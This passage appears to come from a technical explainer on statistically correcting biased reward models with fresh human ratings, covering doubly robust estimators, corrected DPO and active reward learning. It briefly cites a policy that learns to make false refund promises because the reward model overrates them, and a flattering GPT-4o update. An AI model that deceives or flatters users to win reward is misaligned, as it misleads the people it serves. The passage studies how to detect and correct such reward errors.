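Rollouts are easy to generate, so $N$ can be large enough to make the second term negligible. That leaves the variance of the residuals divided by the number of new ratings.

The model therefore helps only if the residuals vary less than the ratings do. The Alexa team's reward model had a mean squared error of 0.96, against 0.99 for always predicting the average. If we take these figures as the variances of the residuals and the ratings, 200 new ratings give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.96/200}=0.0693$ with the model and $\sqrt{0.99/200}=0.0704$ without it. About 194 ratings with the model are therefore as precise as 200 without it. A model that explained half the variance would reduce the standard error to 0.050, the same as 400 ratings without a model.

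A bad reward model can even make the estimate noisier than the average of the ratings alone. One example is the reward model that gave 4.5 to a false promise of a refund, when people's true satisfaction with it was 1.5. The policy trained on it with $\beta=0.2$ makes the false promise 12% of the time, and its mean score is 3.66 although its mean true satisfaction is 3.31. If ratings of a given reply have a standard deviation of 1.4, correcting the mean score with 200 ratings gives an estimate that averages 3.31, with a standard error of 0.120. The average of the 200 ratings alone has a standard error of 0.109. The model gives its highest scores to the worst replies, so the differences between ratings and scores vary more than the ratings do.

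The usual remedy is to give the model an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i+\lambda\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat r(\tilde y_j)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat r(y_i)\Big).$$

The bracket averages zero, so any fixed $\lambda$ leaves the estimate unbiased. With many rollouts the best choice is $\mathrm{Cov}(s,\hat r)/\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)$, which reduces the variance of the plain average by a factor of $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between ratings and scores. (In the false-promise example the best $\lambda$ is about −1.9, because high scores go with bad replies.)

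This method has several names. Simulation researchers call the bracket a control variate. "Prediction-powered inference" dates from 2023, but Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that its estimate of a mean is identical to the difference estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976. The version with $\lambda$ corresponds to their generalised regression estimator. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) draws the same parallel and adds that most of the newer work goes beyond means to problems such as regression coefficients.

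*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) uses the method to estimate how often people prefer one chatbot to another, not to train a chatbot. The method reduces the number of human ratings needed by a share of $\rho^2$, which a developer can estimate in advance from a few ratings. The saving was at most 12.2% with off-the-shelf AI judges ($\rho \approx 0.35$) and 24.8% with a judge fine-tuned on people's choices about other chatbots ($\rho \approx 0.50$). Noise in the ratings also limits the saving. In the false-promise example, even a perfect model of satisfaction would save only 18%.

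### Ratings of an older policy's replies

Often the developer has ratings only for an older policy's replies. The correction can still work if each residual gets a weight equal to the reply's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\big(s_i-\hat r(y_i)\big).$$

Ackermann and colleagues used similar weights to refit the reward model, whereas here the model stays unchanged. Statisticians call the corrected estimate doubly robust because it is right on average if either the weights or the reward model is right. Correct weights make the weighted residuals cancel the model's error, while a correct model makes the residuals average zero, so wrong weights do no harm. When both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias is roughly the product of the two errors, so weights that are 10% off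 leave about a tenth of the model's error.

Large weights make the correction very noisy. The old policy made the false promise 0.1% of the time and the new one makes it 11.6% of the time, so each old reply containing it gets a weight of 116. A sample of 200 rated replies from the old policy has an 82% chance of containing no false promise, in which case the correction misses the problem entirely. If the sample contains one, that reply lowers the estimate by about 1.7 points, five times the error that needs correcting. The standard error is 0.87, compared with 0.12 for 200 fresh ratings, and matching that precision would take about 10,400 old ratings.

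Developers often clip the weights to reduce this noise, but in this example a limit of 1.25 would let the correction remove only about 1% of the model's error.

### From a better average to a better policy

A corrected average shows the developer that people like the new policy less than its score suggests. It does not help training, because adding the same correction to every score leaves the differences between replies' scores unchanged. Mozer describes the equivalent mistake in randomised trials where a machine scores the outcomes. A single correction pooled over both groups cancels out when the researcher compares them. The remaining bias is the difference between the machine's average errors in the two groups, and collecting more labels does not reduce it. Correcting each group separately solves this problem.

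In the refund example, the developer could sort the 200 fresh ratings by the model's score. About 23 would be for replies scoring above 4, which are all false promises. Their residuals average −3, with a standard error of 0.29, so the correction lowers their score from 4.5 to about 1.5, and further training would discourage false promises. This works because the replies scoring above 4 happen to be the ones the model overrates. If honest replies also scored above 4, the same correction would lower their scores too.

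Another option is to correct the policy's update:

$$\hat g=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat r(\tilde y_j)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s_i-\hat r(y_i)\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i).$$

This estimate of the gradient of the mean rating is unbiased and needs no groups, but it needs many ratings. Suppose the policy gives the refund reply half the time and the apology half the time, and the reward model scores them equally. The reward model's gradient is then zero, while the true gradient is 0.05. With 200 fresh ratings, the correction averages 0.05 with a standard error of 0.0495, so the developer has replaced a bias of 0.05 with a random error of about the same size. Each update changes the policy, so the next correction needs new ratings or a reweighting of the old ones.

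### Training experiments

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, built a doubly robust estimate of how often people would prefer a policy's reply to the reference policy's. They first tested it for evaluation, on a system that completes film reviews and has a true rate of 68.1%. When they replaced the preference model with random numbers and took the reference probabilities from the wrong language model, the estimate was poor and hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons. Correcting either part reduced the error substantially, as the theory predicts. The results are averages over 500 simulations, so they are good evidence for the estimator, although a sentiment classifier replaced the human raters.

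Xu and colleagues then trained policies to maximise the estimate, which corrects the policy update. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policies' summaries beat those from seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. In dialogue, the version with a Bradley–Terry preference model won 57% of the time against PPO and performed about as well as DPO. They clipped the weights during training, so the estimate is no longer strictly guaranteed to be unbiased.

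In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) also correct the policy update. They use a large set of comparisons labelled by a cheap AI judge and a smaller set with trusted labels. On the trusted set, they compute the DPO loss once with the AI judge's labels and once with the trusted labels, then subtract the weighted difference from the loss on the large set. To test this method, they deliberately biased the judges towards the first reply listed, the longer reply or the reply most like the judge's own writing. The biased judges agreed with the trusted labels only 63% to 67% of the time. The table gives the trained policies' win rates when 20% of the labels were trusted.

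| Task | DPO on the mixed labels | Corrected DPO | DPO with trusted labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction recovered between 29% and 55% of the loss caused by the biased labels. The gain in dialogue is about as large as its margin of error, and each figure comes from a single trained policy. The AI model Claude Haiku 5.5 provided the trusted labels for summaries and dialogue and also judged the results. The gains were smaller when a GPT model was the judge, at 2.2 points for summaries and 1.6 for dialogue.

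Weighting for the difference between the two sets of replies mattered little. Without it, the corrected summaries won 74.0% of the time instead of 74.6%, well within the margin of error. A second method, which generates new replies during training, keeps its weights between 0.8 and 1.25. Widening this range to 0.7–1.43 should reduce bias, but it lowered the win rate for summaries by about one percentage point, presumably because it added noise.

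Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, argue that insisting on zero bias is a mistake when human labels are scarce. They prove that the variance of an unbiased correction is at least $S/n$, where $S$ is the part of the variation in the human-labelled gradients that the AI-labelled gradients can't predict. More AI labels do not reduce it. Their method applies only a fraction $a$ of the correction. If $B$ is the size of the bias in the AI-labelled gradient, the best fraction is

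$$a=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}.$$

The same trade-off applies to a corrected average. With a bias of 0.35 and a standard error of 0.12 for the correction, the best fraction of the correction to apply is 0.89. If the bias were only 0.05, the best fraction would be 0.15, and the typical error would then be 0.046, compared with 0.05 for no correction and 0.12 for a full one. But the developer must estimate $B$ from the same few ratings, and a bias of 0.05 is hard to detect with a standard error of 0.12.

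Frankel and colleagues used this method to fit reward models, training only the output layer of a small language model. In one test, about 780 comparisons kept their original labels, and each of the rest had a 20% chance of having its label reversed. The reward model reached 77% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for the 780 labels alone. Random reversals are an easy case for a biased method because they don't change which reply is preferred on average.

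In a harder test, with 5% trusted labels, the other labels came from weaker reward models.

| Weaker model's agreement with people | Trusted labels only | Unbiased correction | Frankel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 66% | 71% |

In the last row, the model's labels match people's preferences half the time, so they carry little information about those preferences. Yet using them raised accuracy by five points. Some of the method's advantage may therefore come from something else, such as steadier training.

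They also applied the method to policy updates. With DPO and 5% trusted labels, the policy ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 69% for the unbiased correction. With GRPO on school mathematics, where a program checked the answers to 5% of the prompts and a reward model scored the rest, the policy solved 72.1% of test problems, 1.5 to 2 points more than with the unbiased correction.

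The trusted labels in these training experiments came from existing datasets, AI models or automatic checks. None of the three teams asked people to rate the trained policy's replies, where a reward model's errors tend to be largest.

### Choosing whom and what to ask

If the developer can collect only a few ratings, it makes sense to choose carefully which replies to rate. Mozer recommends Neyman allocation (1934), which assigns more ratings to groups where the prediction errors vary more. Even fixing each group's share of the ratings in advance helps. In the refund example, rating 23 replies that score above 4 and 177 of the others, and correcting the groups separately, reduces the standard error of the overall average from 0.120 to 0.099.

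Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, used the reward model's uncertainty to decide when to ask users for ratings. Paid users phoned a system that recommends restaurants in Cambridge. The reward model was a Gaussian process, which predicts from similar past cases and estimates its own uncertainty. After each call, it estimated the probability that the call had succeeded. After the early calls, the system asked the user whether the call had succeeded only if this probability was between 0.15 and 0.85. Otherwise it used the prediction. The policy received 20 points for success and lost one point for each turn. The policy and the reward model learned together from scratch, although the team had already trained the part that summarises each call on 8,565 earlier calls, without using the ratings of those calls.

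Across three training runs, the system asked users to rate 454 of 2,550 calls. Between calls 500 and 850, users reported success 90.9% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a system that asked after every call and trained on the raw answers. The standard errors are about one point each, so chance variation among callers is unlikely to explain the gap, but three runs per method are too few to show how much the trained policies vary between runs. Su and colleagues think the system did better because its reward model allows for noise in the answers. Users often forgot part of their assigned task or answered carelessly, and a single wrong answer has less effect on a model fitted to many calls than on a policy trained directly on it.

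When the system asks users for ratings only if the model is unsure, the rated calls are no longer a random sample. Among the 2,096 calls the system didn't ask about, users considered 204 to be failures, and the model classified only 52% of those correctly. It confidently rewarded the other 98 or so as successes, and the system didn't request the ratings that could have corrected these errors. A developer can make an unbiased correction possible again by also asking about, say, a random tenth of the confident cases and counting each of those answers ten times.

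Recent work on language models repeats the cycle of rating, fitting and training, and chooses which replies to show people. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) says the main difficulty is finding pairs whose uncertainty matters for improving the policy. Two terrible replies may have very uncertain scores, but learning which is worse hardly helps. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) trains a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty, and chooses the pairs of replies that should be most informative to compare. The paper projects that this method could eventually need a thousand times fewer comparisons than collecting them all in advance. Performance also tended to collapse partway through the repeated training, and the method needed an extra adjustment to prevent this.

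### What fresh ratings cannot correct

All these methods move the reward model's scores towards people's ratings, so they can make the model worse where ratings and satisfaction differ. If the model scores apologies correctly but people overrate them by 0.6, the correction raises the model's scores for apologies by the same amount. Choosing at random whom to ask doesn't help if dissatisfied people are less likely to answer. Fresh ratings also didn't prevent the flattering GPT-4o update, because users liked it.

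Asking a different question can help. Su and colleagues asked callers whether they had found all the information they wanted, which they acknowledge may be too simple a measure for many commercial systems. In the cancelled flight example, a developer could ask a few travellers a month later whether the refund had arrived and whether the chatbot's advice had helped. The same estimator would correct the model towards those answers.
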